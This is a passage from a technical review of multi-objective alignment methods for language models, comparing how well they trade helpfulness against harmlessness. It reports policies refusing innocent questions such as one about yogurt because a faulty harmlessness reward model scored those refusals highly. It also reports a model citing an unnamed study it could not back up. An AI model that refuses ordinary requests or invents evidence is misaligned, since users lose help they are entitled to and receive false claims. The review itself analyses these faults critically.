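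MAESTRO's best return across preference vectors is lower than that of the merged experts, though it makes up for this at other vectors. This best return, which is the worst return plus the gap, is 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.32 for Rewarded Soups and 2.41 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the figures are 2.19, 2.35 and 2.49. A developer whose users mostly want one of the extremes might still prefer the merged experts.

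A small gap doesn't by itself make a policy good. The policy that always gives B has a gap of zero, while the ideal policy for the wasp question has a gap of 0.30. MAESTRO has both a small gap and the highest average reward, so the model is clearly using the weights.

Summaries gave much weaker results. The objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the original post, two goals that conflict little.

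| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Worst return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | −0.27 ± 0.01 | 1.96 ± 0.04 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.02 | −0.18 ± 0.00 | 2.26 ± 0.04 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.24 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |
| Panacea | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | −0.62 ± 0.04 | 3.14 ± 0.04 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | −0.28 ± 0.03 | 2.15 ± 0.21 |

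MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume, but its lead over Bone Soups is less than a tenth of MAESTRO's standard deviation. It ranks third on average weighted reward, behind Panacea and Bone Soups, and fourth out of five on worst return, the quantity closest to what the method is designed to improve.

The five-seed results don't include MORLHF, but Lee and colleagues compare it with MAESTRO on plotted fronts. On dialogue, MAESTRO's single model matches or exceeds the separately trained MORLHF models. This suggests that sharing parameters reduces performance little, if at all, but it doesn't establish how small $\varepsilon$ is, because the MORLHF models are not exactly optimal either. With three objectives on BeaverTails, MAESTRO also covered a wider region than the merging methods and Rewards-in-Context.

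### Is the adversary responsible?

The most direct test of the adversary, run on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, compares MAESTRO with the same training under three fixed distributions. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the best fixed distribution, with both parameters set to 5, matched MAESTRO's range but earned somewhat lower rewards. For humour and helpfulness, none of the three covered all the regions that MAESTRO reached.

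The adaptive distribution is therefore at least as good as the best of these three, and the developer does not have to know which one to pick. But three settings are a coarse search, and the test does not include a distribution that changes on a fixed schedule, for example from uniform to centre-heavy. If the benefit comes from the order of training, such a schedule might work as well as an adversary without needing extra responses.

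Part of MAESTRO's performance comes from its prompt. After the weights, a system message defines each objective and instructs the model to prioritise those with higher weights. Removing this message reduced coverage at the extremes, and the message helped most with humour and helpfulness. It describes humour as brief and casual, with quick questions or playful asides. The humour classifier rewards the same style, so the definition describes fairly directly how to score well.

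### New objectives through the prompt

Because the weights and definitions are in the prompt, a trained model can be given objectives it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues took the model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only its prompt, and tested it on humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse, and repeated both tests on two datasets. The transferred models traced most of a Pareto front, which the base model could not do with the same prompts.

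The evidence supports a narrower claim than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that MAESTRO teaches a general ability to act on a preference stated in the prompt. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective is new in each test. Length could also explain some of the transfer. Refusals are short, and so are replies that score well on the humour classifier, while the prompt defines helpfulness as thorough and detailed. A model that learned to write more as the weight on helpfulness rose would do reasonably well on either pair. Transfer to two new objectives, neither closely tied to length, would be more convincing.

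### Training cost

Lee and colleagues measured the total training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using an A100 graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| MORLHF (11 models) | 101.94 |

MORLHF averages 9.27 hours per model, so one MAESTRO run takes about as long as training for a single fixed preference vector. The adversary adds only eight responses to each batch of 64. MAESTRO takes less time than the other methods because it needs only one run of one epoch, whereas Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train two experts, and Rewards-in-Context and Panacea use extra stages or epochs.

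A prompt-conditioned policy with a fixed distribution of preference vectors would take as little time to train as MAESTRO if the developer chose the right distribution on the first try. Trying three distributions would take about 27 hours. MAESTRO avoids that search but adds other settings, including the adversary's step size, which Lee and colleagues tripled for three objectives.

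## What the user's numbers mean and who supplies them

The meaning of a request such as (0.5, 0.5) depends on the method. Most methods multiply the rewards by these numbers, some treat the numbers as target scores, and one recent method replaces all but one of them with minimum levels. The same request can therefore lead to different answers. What the numbers mean also affects whether anyone could sensibly choose them, which matters because users rarely supply them.

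### Four readings of one request

The user's numbers are weights in a sum, so their ratio works like an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. At (0.8, 0.2), a user would accept losing up to four points of harmlessness for one more point of helpfulness. At (0.5, 0.5), the rate is one for one. For the question about the wasps' nest, the answer with the highest weighted sum at equal weights is B, which gives most of the instructions and advice on protective clothing.

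Directional Preference Alignment treats the numbers as a direction in reward space, so their squares must add up to one. The request (0.5, 0.5) becomes about (0.71, 0.71), which again selects B. But a helpfulness of 0.8 can lead to a different response depending on whether the numbers are a direction or weights. The direction (0.8, 0.6) selects B, while the weights (0.8, 0.2) select A, the full instructions without warnings.

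If the numbers are target scores, C is the response closest to them. The penalty in Multi-Objective Control also treats the numbers as targets, and the method combines this reading with the first.

A fourth possibility is that a number sets a minimum score. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose harmlessness is at least 0.5. If every response has to meet the minimum, the best policy always gives B. If only the average has to meet it, the best policy gives A a third of the time and B the rest, for average scores of (0.8, 0.5).

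| Meaning of (0.5, 0.5) | Response selected |
|---|---|
| Weights in a sum | B |
| Direction (rescaled) | B |
| Target scores | C |
| Minimum harmlessness of 0.5 for every response | B |
| Minimum harmlessness of 0.5 on average | A one third of the time, B two thirds |

The arbitrary scale of reward scores also affects the readings differently. If someone adds 0.5 to every harmlessness score, the weighted sum still selects B. But A is now the closest response to the target and also meets the minimum, so both of those readings select A. Changing the scale of one reward can change the weighted sum's choice too, which is why MO-ODPO rescales its rewards. A user who doesn't know how the developer scaled the rewards therefore can't know what entering 0.5 will do under any of these readings.

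### An answer that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the model could also give a fifth answer, E, which explains how to use a shop-bought spray from a distance and recommends a professional for anything larger. E scores (0.4, 0.8). No other answer dominates it, because B is less harmless and D, the advice to call a professional, is less helpful, so E is on the Pareto front.

But no weighted sum is highest at E. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, E scores $0.8 - 0.4w$, B scores 0.7 and D scores $1 - 0.9w$. E beats B only when $w$ is below 0.25 and D only when $w$ is above 0.4. No weight meets both conditions, so E is an unsupported point.

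As in the Panacea example, a policy that chooses at random does better than E. Giving B half the time and D half the time averages (0.4, 0.85), which is as helpful as E and more harmless. If random policies are allowed, E is no longer on the front, and weighted sums miss only the mixtures.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses two toy problems to argue against weighted sums. In both, the input $x$ and the response $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. DPO missed large parts of the front when it was trained on one objective, on pairs where both objectives agreed, or on a single weighted sum. Choosing the best response subject to a minimum on the second reward came close to the front.

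The two problems support different conclusions. The first has the rewards

$$r_1 = e^x + \sqrt{y} - y, \qquad r_2 = -\sin x - y^2$$

For a fixed $x$, both are concave in $y$, so varying the weights would reach every point on the front. The failure there comes from training on one fixed weighting. The second problem has the rewards

$$r_1 = (x+y)^2, \qquad r_2 = \log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

Raising $y$ always improves the first reward and worsens the second, so every $y$ is on the front. But both rewards are convex in $y$, so any weighted sum of them is highest at an end of the range and selects only $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. With $x$ at 0, the middle response $y = 0.5$ earns (0.25, −0.41), while a coin toss between the two ends averages (0.50, −0.35), which is better on both rewards. The reply about random choices also applies here.

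Language models normally sample their responses, so they can make random choices. A model with one shared set of parameters may not learn the exact mixture of B and D at any single preference vector, but with a preference-conditioned policy the developer can easily get around this by drawing the vector at random for each request. Even a model that always gives its most likely response can produce a mixture across prompts, by answering some as B would and others as D would. The fronts in the experiments are averages over many prompts, so unsupported points probably matter little for them.

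They matter more to a person who asks only once, because that person gets either B or D, never the average. The Tchebycheff rule from the Panacea experiments would select E when helpfulness has between 18% and 33% of the weight. The KL penalty also makes the limit less strict. With $\beta$ at 0.2, a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness, and a reference model that gives all five answers equally often, the optimal policy still gives E 24% of the time, compared with 31% for D and 26% for B.

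### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced results

Even when weighted sums can reach every point on the front, equal steps in the weights rarely produce equal steps in the results. Maximizing a weighted sum selects the point where the slope of the front matches the exchange rate set by the weights. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a small change in the weights moves the result a long way along it. At a sharp bend, many different weights lead to almost the same point.

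Suppose the second reward on the front is $1 - r_1^2$, where $r_1$ is the first reward and lies between 0 and 1. With weights of $w$ on the first reward and $1-w$ on the second, the weighted sum is highest at $r_1 = w/(2(1-w))$, capped at 1.

| Weight on the first reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the first reward about twice as much as moving it from 0 to 0.2, and all weights from 0.7 upwards give the same result. A slider marked in weights therefore has dead zones and sudden jumps, even if the model is perfect.

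### MOPO: minimum levels instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that weights mean much to users at all, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Their method, MOPO, makes one objective primary and sets minimum levels for the rest:

$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_k(\pi \succ \mu) \geq b_k \;\text{ for every other objective } k$$

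Here $P_k(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the probability that a judge who considers only objective $k$ prefers a response from the policy $\pi$ to one from $\mu$, the policy that wrote the training data. The minimum levels $b_k$ are therefore win rates between 0 and 1, which avoids arbitrary reward scales. For example, a harmlessness level of 0.5 means that a judge who considers only harmlessness should prefer $\pi$'s response to $\mu$'s at least half the time. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

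The minimum applies to the average, not to each response. If $\mu$ gives the five wasp answers equally often and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 37% of comparisons on harmlessness and B wins 51%. Without the KL penalty, a minimum of 0.5 would still allow the policy to give A one time in ten.

The solution looks familiar. For each minimum level there is a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_k$, and the best policy is

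$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P_1(y \succ \mu) + \sum_k \lambda_k P_k(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the optimum for a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the primary objective and a multiplier $\lambda_k$ as the weight on each of the others. Training raises a multiplier when its objective is below the minimum and lowers it when the objective is above it. MOPO therefore still uses weights, but the algorithm finds them. In the earlier example with a minimum average reward of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5, which corresponds to weights of two thirds and one third, where A and B tie.

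Win rates estimated from a finite dataset can be too high, and a policy that relied on them could fall below its required minimum in use. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to responses that did badly, within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. The loss printed for the practical algorithm has a plus sign in an exponent where the derivation has a minus. The plus sign, which may be a misprint, would make the estimate optimistic.

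In practice, the right minimum levels are unknown, so MOPO regularly resets them to a fraction of what a slightly older version of the policy achieved. It also replaces the reference model with that version. This avoids a search for the right levels but weakens the guarantee, because the minimums can fall at each reset. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that dropped to its minimum after every reset could be at 59% of its original level after five resets.

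With Zephyr-7B, MOPO's normalised scores were 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM and 0.43 and 0.46 for Rewards-in-Context. With Mistral-7B, PARM scored slightly higher than MOPO on helpfulness (0.48 to 0.45) and matched it on harmlessness. These scores are averages over five runs, and the baselines' scores come from their best preference vectors. MOPO's policy doesn't take the minimum levels as input, so each new set of minimums apparently needs another training run.

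Minimum levels are most natural when the objective has a unit people understand. In one test, Agnihotri and colleagues required responses to be as helpful as possible within a set range of lengths, and the average length fell within the range every time. Users can more easily ask for "between 50 and 100 tokens" than for a weight of 0.3 on brevity.

### What comparisons can reveal about separate objectives

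Weights are useful only if each one applies to the objective the user has in mind. Most language-model methods ensure this by collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system could learn without such labels, from people who only compare two options.

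In this setting, a person comparing two options can say that the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or the two are incomparable. "Incomparable" fits pairs such as A and D, where each option is much better on a different objective. Ordinary preference data collection forces a choice or discards the pair, which loses information about where the objectives conflict.

Their model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each of the four replies a score and turning the scores into probabilities. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the differences between the two options on two objectives. The scores are

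$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2), \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2), \qquad \alpha, \qquad \tfrac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2| + \beta$$

in the order above, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the person's habits. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The last score grows as the objectives disagree. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, people would call A and D incomparable 44% of the time, but B and C only 25%.

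Learning from such replies is harder than ordinary reward modelling. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly has a convex loss, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. An "incomparable" reply has to be likely when the first option is far ahead on one objective or far ahead on the other, and unlikely midway between these cases, where the options are equal. The loss for that reply is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

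Under this model, perfect knowledge of how people reply determines the sum of their objectives, but not everything about the individual ones. With two objectives, it determines each one except for their order and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives explain the same replies, so no amount of data can separate them.

This changes what a user's number does. If the learned objectives exaggerate or understate the conflict, a requested weight of $w$ acts like a true weight of

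$$\tfrac{1}{2} + c\,\big(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

for some unknown $c$. If $c$ is 0.5, a request for 80% helpfulness has the effect of 65%, and the user gets B to the wasp question instead of A. If the order of the objectives is also wrong, the effect is 35%. Only equal weights are safe, because the learned and true objectives always have the same best policy there. The results assume that people reply according to the model, and the only demonstration is a small grid world. Still, they are a good reason to keep labels for different objectives separate.

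### Predicting the weights from the prompt

If the user supplies no numbers, a system could prepare for the least favourable weights. In the wasp example, it would give everyone B, and users would lose the control that preference conditioning is meant to provide.

Another option is to predict the weights from the prompt. A request for medical advice may call for more caution than a request for a limerick. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train a small network to do this alongside the language model. The network reads the prompt and outputs a preference vector, which a second small network converts into another vector. The language model adds this second vector to its final hidden state before predicting each token.

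Training alternates between the two parts:

1. The weight network predicts a preference vector for each prompt, and the language model writes a response conditioned on it.
2. The reward models score the responses, and the best-scoring 70% go into the training set.
3. The language model learns to reproduce these responses with supervised fine-tuning, while the weight network stays fixed.
4. The weight network then learns to predict vectors that make the same responses more probable, while the language model stays fixed.

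The fourth step also pulls the prediction towards reference weights computed from the reward scores. The reference weight for objective $k$ is proportional to $\exp(r_k/0.5)$, so A gets about (0.86, 0.14) and B gets (0.5, 0.5). C gets (0.45, 0.55), nearly the same as B, because the weights depend only on the difference between the two scores, not on overall quality.

These weights describe the response, not the person who asked. If the model tends to answer questions about wasps with A, the network learns that such questions call for helpfulness, regardless of what users would have wanted. The reward models are the training loop's only source of information about users.

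The experiments don't test the predictions directly either. To compare their method with others, Xu and colleagues set the preference vectors by hand and plotted the resulting fronts. With Qwen3-4B, their front lay outside those of the baselines on two pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and helpfulness with humour. With a much smaller model on summaries, it was about level with Rewarded Soups on one pair. These results suggest that adaptive weights help training, but they don't show whether the predicted weights suit users.

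In an ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the network with weights computed directly from reward scores, and the results were worse than with random weights. The computed weights may cluster around whatever trade-off the model already makes, whereas random weights cover the whole simplex.

The vector's direct effect on the model is also quite limited. Because the output layer is linear, adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state changes each word's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the text so far. More weight on harmlessness might make "sorry" more likely at every position. An early "sorry" can change the rest of a response, which may explain why the method works as well as it does.

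### Inferring the trade-off from examples

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to state a weight, and their choices can greatly narrow the range of possible weights. A user who prefers B to A puts less than two thirds of the weight on helpfulness. If the same user also prefers B to D, that weight is above one third, so the two choices have ruled out two thirds of the preference simplex.

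Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, build a reward model that works from such choices. Its input includes example pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The model infers what the examples have in common and scores new responses accordingly, without changing its parameters.

For each response, the model outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence. The difference between two utilities gives the probability of preferring one response, $\sigma(u_1 - u_2)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The confidence determines how narrow a distribution the model places around that probability. Training rewards correct predictions and charges a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, with a weight of $\lambda/N$ for $N$ examples. For a single training pair, the best probability to assign to the preferred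 response is

$$\frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, this is 92% for one example and 99.4% for sixteen, so the model should become more certain with more examples, but never completely certain.

To test whether the model follows the strength of a preference as well as its direction, Hong and colleagues reversed the preference in a share of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new moral dilemmas. The two shares would ideally match, but the average gap was about 10 percentage points with eight examples and 8 points with 64 examples. The KL penalty seems to account for much of this accuracy. In a separate test with 32 examples, the gap was 10 points with the penalty and 25 points without it.

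They also mixed examples that the model should answer with examples it should refuse. Raising the share of examples to answer made the reward model better at recognising good answers and worse at recognising justified refusals, so the mixture acted as a preference vector. With Qwen3-4B, some mixtures gave high accuracy on both, which suggests that the two goals conflict little when prompts are clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

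A reward model only scores text, so a language model still has to write it. Hong and colleagues used their reward model to train a small language model on mathematics, which worked slightly better than rewarding correct final answers (53.8% against 50.4% on a standard test). They did not use it to steer a policy between helpfulness and harmlessness. That would require training on many sets of examples, or generating several responses and picking the highest-scoring one.

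### Who may turn harmlessness down

Every method that covers the whole simplex accepts a weight of zero on harmlessness. The papers mostly present this range as an advantage. Hong and colleagues, for instance, report that their model followed examples favouring harmful or dishonest responses with up to 89% accuracy, and they count this as evidence of steerability. The Rewards-in-Context paper is more cautious and warns about malicious users.

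One argument for letting users put a low weight on harmlessness is that harmlessness models sometimes reward evasion, which doesn't help a user with an innocent question. A weight of zero also expresses indifference to the harmlessness score, not a request for harm. However, the person choosing the weight is often not the one at risk, and indifference can cause other problems. Xu and colleagues asked their model whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With no weight on harmlessness, it cited an unnamed study as finding them twice as likely to have affairs. At equal weights, it replied that it lacked the evidence.

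A developer can limit the range in several ways, which differ more than they seem to. The table shows what each one permits for the original wasp question when a user asks for maximum helpfulness.

| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A every time |
| Harmlessness has at least 20% of the weight | A every time |
| Harmlessness is at least 0.5 on average | A one third of the time, B two thirds |
| Harmlessness is at least 0.5 in every response | B every time |

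The minimum weight has no effect here because it would have to exceed one third to exclude A, and this threshold is different for every prompt. Consistent with this, MO-ODPO's model gave an unsafe answer about spiking a drink at the same weight. A minimum on average safety, as in MOPO, is better, but it lets a policy offset dangerous answers with very safe ones elsewhere.

Checking each response separately seems most sensible for serious harms, with the user's numbers used only to choose among the responses that pass. The check also has to sit outside the prompt, because a user might override a prompt-conditioned model's preference weights by typing new ones, or mislead a model that learns from examples by supplying reversed ones. The check still depends on how well the scoring model judges responses. If that model gives high scores to refusals of safe questions, as Lee and colleagues found,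 a strict minimum would block useful answers as well as dangerous ones.

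## How far the comparisons between methods can be trusted

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) beats Rewarded Soups in one paper and loses to it in another. On harmlessness and helpfulness, He and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 9.257 for RiC and 8.905 for Rewarded Soups, while Lee and colleagues measured 6.603 for RiC and 8.790 for Rewarded Soups. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with LoRA, tested the two methods at the same eleven preference vectors, and apparently used the same reward models. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-ran both methods as baselines in *ParetoHqD* and found RiC far ahead.

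| Team | Prompts | Objectives | RiC | Rewarded Soups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Anthropic dialogue | Harmless, helpful | 9.257 | 8.905 | 1.04 |
| He and colleagues | Anthropic dialogue | Humorous, helpful | 6.692 | 6.100 | 1.10 |
| Gu and colleagues | Anthropic dialogue | Harmless, helpful | 0.6325 | 0.3605 | 1.75 |
| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails | Harmless, helpful | 6.603 | 8.790 | 0.75 |
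| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails | Humorous, helpful | 4.547 | 5.540 | 0.82 |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit posts | Summary quality, faithfulness | 1.321 | 0.923 | 1.43 |

### A ranking that depends on the dataset

RiC leads on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and on Reddit summaries, the two text tasks on which Yang and colleagues first tested it. It trails on BeaverTails, which they did not use.

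Differences between the datasets could explain this. RiC relies on text in the prompt for control, and that text may have less effect in BeaverTails' longer prompts. Rewarded Soups doesn't use such text. Lee and colleagues also kept RiC's 20,000 steps of supervised training, although BeaverTails has about 30,000 training prompts and Anthropic's dataset has 161,000. At the same batch size, RiC would pass through the smaller dataset about five times as often, which makes overfitting more likely. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

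The reversal also appears in average weighted reward, which needs no reference point, so it isn't just an artefact of hypervolume. On harmlessness and helpfulness in BeaverTails, Rewarded Soups scores 0.98 on this measure against 0.83. On summaries, RiC's hypervolume is 43% larger, but both methods have an average weighted reward of 0.33, so whether RiC looks much better or no different depends on the measure.

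### Why hypervolumes don't share a scale

The absolute numbers vary even more than the rankings. On summary quality and faithfulness, He and colleagues report a hypervolume of 14.052 for RiC, more than ten times the 1.321 that Lee and colleagues report for the same method and objectives.

Part of the difference comes from reward scaling. He and colleagues also apply MOC's reward normalisation to the rewards they compare. Gu and colleagues use a different normalisation, which puts all their hypervolumes below 1. Halving the scale of two rewards cuts every hypervolume to a quarter. Such rescaling leaves the rankings and ratios within a paper unchanged, as long as the reference point is rescaled too.

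Ratios therefore remove the effect of a common scale, but they still differ between papers. Two papers, one by He and colleagues and one by Gu and colleagues, used the same dialogue dataset, objectives and base model, yet RiC's lead over Rewarded Soups was 4% in one and 75% in the other. Different reference points could explain much of this gap, since a more distant reference point adds a large area that all methods share, which makes the percentage lead smaller.

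The choice of reference point can decide which method wins. Lee and colleagues take the worst score on each objective across all the methods they compare, then subtract a tenth of the range. Suppose one method always gives answer B to the wasp question, with rewards of (0.7, 0.7), and another gives A or D depending on the weights, with rewards of (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0). The table applies the rule to these two methods alone, then again with a very poor third method added.

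| Methods compared | Reference point | Hypervolume of always B | Hypervolume of A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| These two | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| These two and one scoring (−2, −2) | (−2.3, −2.3) | 9.00 | 10.08 |

Adding a bad baseline reverses the ranking of the other two methods, although their responses haven't changed. The baseline moves the hypervolume reference point farther away, which makes extreme results count for more than balanced ones. Choosing the reference point this way is reasonable within a single comparison, but the resulting hypervolumes can't be reused in a comparison with different baselines.

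The number of preference vectors matters too. MODPO's hypervolume was 40% of RiC's in the paper by He and colleagues, which used a single MODPO model, and 80% in the paper by Gu and colleagues, which used five. But the number of models can't explain all of the disagreement between the papers. Both teams trained five MORLHF models, yet MORLHF reached 98% of RiC's hypervolume in the first paper and 60% in the second.

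Readers could compare hypervolumes from different papers only if the papers used the same prompts and reward models, and published the average reward vector for each preference vector in the reward models' original units. Readers could then recompute the hypervolumes from a common reference point.

### High scores for broken answers

Gu and colleagues also checked whether the responses behind the fronts were usable. Their method, ParetoHqD, trains a separate model for each preference vector, so it isn't a direct alternative to a preference-conditioned policy. It collects the dataset's non-dominated responses, then repeats the selection on the remaining responses until it has enough. For each preference vector, it draws a line from the point with the best score on every objective towards a compromise point set by the weights. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the 100 collected responses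 closest to that line. A second round adds 50 examples from newly generated responses.

Gu and colleagues flagged responses as broken if they repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. Examples include "How are you?" over and over, and "Sure, here it is:" with nothing after it.

| Method | Flagged responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% | 0.753 |
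| MODPO | 14.0% | 0.507 |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.3% | 0.361 |
| MORLHF | 35.4% | 0.378 |
| RiC | 41.9% | 0.633 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 49.7% | 0.355 |

A method can have a large hypervolume and still produce many bad responses. RiC had the second-largest hypervolume, even though the check flagged about two fifths of its responses. MODPO had a smaller hypervolume but only a third as many flagged responses.

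The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Gu and colleagues count phrases of up to four words, which, taken literally, includes single words, so an answer that used "the" four times would fail. They presumably excluded such cases, since the check flagged only 18.6% of the original Llama-2 model's responses. But longer answers still have more chances to repeat an ordinary phrase, so the check may penalise thoroughness.

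Gu and colleagues blame linear scalarization for the broken text. They argue that responses with very different trade-offs can have the same weighted sum, so a model trained on all of them learns conflicting patterns. But in their own ablation, fine-tuning on the whole dataset produced 35.7% flagged responses, while fine-tuning on only the 100 examples with the highest weighted sums produced 6.7%. Choosing 100 examples by direction instead produced 6.1%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using fewer, better examples, and little came from replacing the weighted sum. MORLHF started from a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset, and its rate of flagged responses is almost the same as that of fine-tuning alone, so its broken answers may come mostly from its starting point.

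### Changing the judge

Every method in these comparisons learns from the reward models that later score it. To see how much this matters, Lee and colleagues rescored the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning, including Rewarded Soups.

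RiC's lead over Rewarded Soups on Anthropic's dataset may therefore depend on the judge as well as the dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest that RiC learns to reproduce the behaviour of particular reward models because it trains on their scores as text. That is plausible, but the other methods also optimise those reward models, so reliance on them can't be the whole explanation. RiC also has no KL penalty, and its mapping sets target scores that few training examples reach. Both could lead it to produce responses that one reward model overrates. The broken answers that Gu and colleagues found could also have contributed, if they occurred in these runs.

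The new scores also exposed a fault in the harmlessness model used in training on Anthropic's dataset. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training model gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out model gave them low ones. Under the held-out models, the harmless end of every method's front on this dataset got worse on both objectives.

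A fault of this kind can make a trade-off appear where none exists. Suppose a useful answer about yogurt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.1. If the harmlessness model gives the answer 0.3 and the refusal 0.9, neither dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto front. A language model that refuses when harmlessness has all the weight then appears perfectly steerable. If a better harmlessness model gives the answer 0.9 and the refusal 0.4, the answer scores higher on both measures, so there is no trade-off between them.

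A front drawn with the faulty scores is still good evidence that the model responds to the preference vector, since the two average scores move in opposite directions as the weights change, but it is only weak evidence that the responses at the harmless end are safer. The averages also don't show which prompts produced the change. A model could get the same average harmlessness score by refusing dangerous questions or by refusing harmless ones.

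Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and should be refused. That is probably true of many prompts, but not all. The question about animals to hunt for fun also comes from this dataset. Hunting is legal in many places, and the model's answer at equal weights seems better than its refusal with all the weight on harmlessness. If the reward models score the refusal higher, BeaverTails has the same problem to some extent.

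Reward models can be poor judges even though they learn from people's choices, which is the reason He and colleagues give for using them. The harmlessness model that rewards the yogurt refusals also learned from people's choices. Held-out reward models are a useful check, but they can share faults with the originals, such as favoring responses of a certain length. Some other studies used large language models as judges, which introduces different biases. Scores that a program can verify are more convincing where the task allows them, as in Karouzos and Aletras's test of the trade-off between correct mathematical answers and compliance with instructions.

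### When the objectives barely conflict

A comparison can also fail because the objectives conflict too little to create much of a trade-off. Lee and colleagues counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, and also computed rank correlations between the models' scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

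| Objectives | Prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | BeaverTails | −0.66 |
| Harmless, helpful | Anthropic dialogue | −0.65 |
| Humorous, helpful | BeaverTails | −0.43 |
| Humorous, helpful | Anthropic dialogue | −0.35 |
| Summary quality, faithfulness | Reddit posts | −0.19 |
| Summary quality (second model), faithfulness | Reddit posts | −0.19 |

These correlations measure conflict between reward models, not between the goals themselves. A harmlessness model that gives high scores to needless refusals will conflict with a helpfulness model more than the goals do, so the correlation of −0.65 on Anthropic's dataset may overstate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

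The last row shows an extreme case, in which Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with a second one. MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and its responses were nearly identical at every preference vector. Even MORLHF's front spread out only slightly, although MORLHF uses a separate model for each vector. They conclude that the two reward models rank responses almost independently, which leaves little of a front to trace.

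But independence alone doesn't remove a trade-off. Suppose that the two rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem then moves the average rewards from their starting values $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ to

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} + \frac{s^2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}\mathbf{w}$$

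Putting all the weight on the first reward raises it by $s^2/\beta$ and changes the second by $\rho s^2/\beta$. The distance between the two ends of the front is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\, s^2\, (1-\rho)}{\beta}$$

If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, the front at −0.19 should be about 72% as long as the front at −0.65, and a front at zero correlation should still be about 61% as long. The front vanishes only if the rewards are perfectly correlated or the scores hardly vary.

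The correlation also can't explain why the second reward model made such a difference. It is almost the same for both models of summary quality (−0.191 and −0.185), and MAESTRO did trace a front with the first. Low variance is a more likely explanation. If the language model's summaries of a post are much alike, or if the second reward model gives them all similar scores, $s^2$ is small and the front is short whatever the correlation. MORLHF's poor spread fits this explanation, since it suggests that the problem lies in the task rather than in how MAESTRO conditions its policy.

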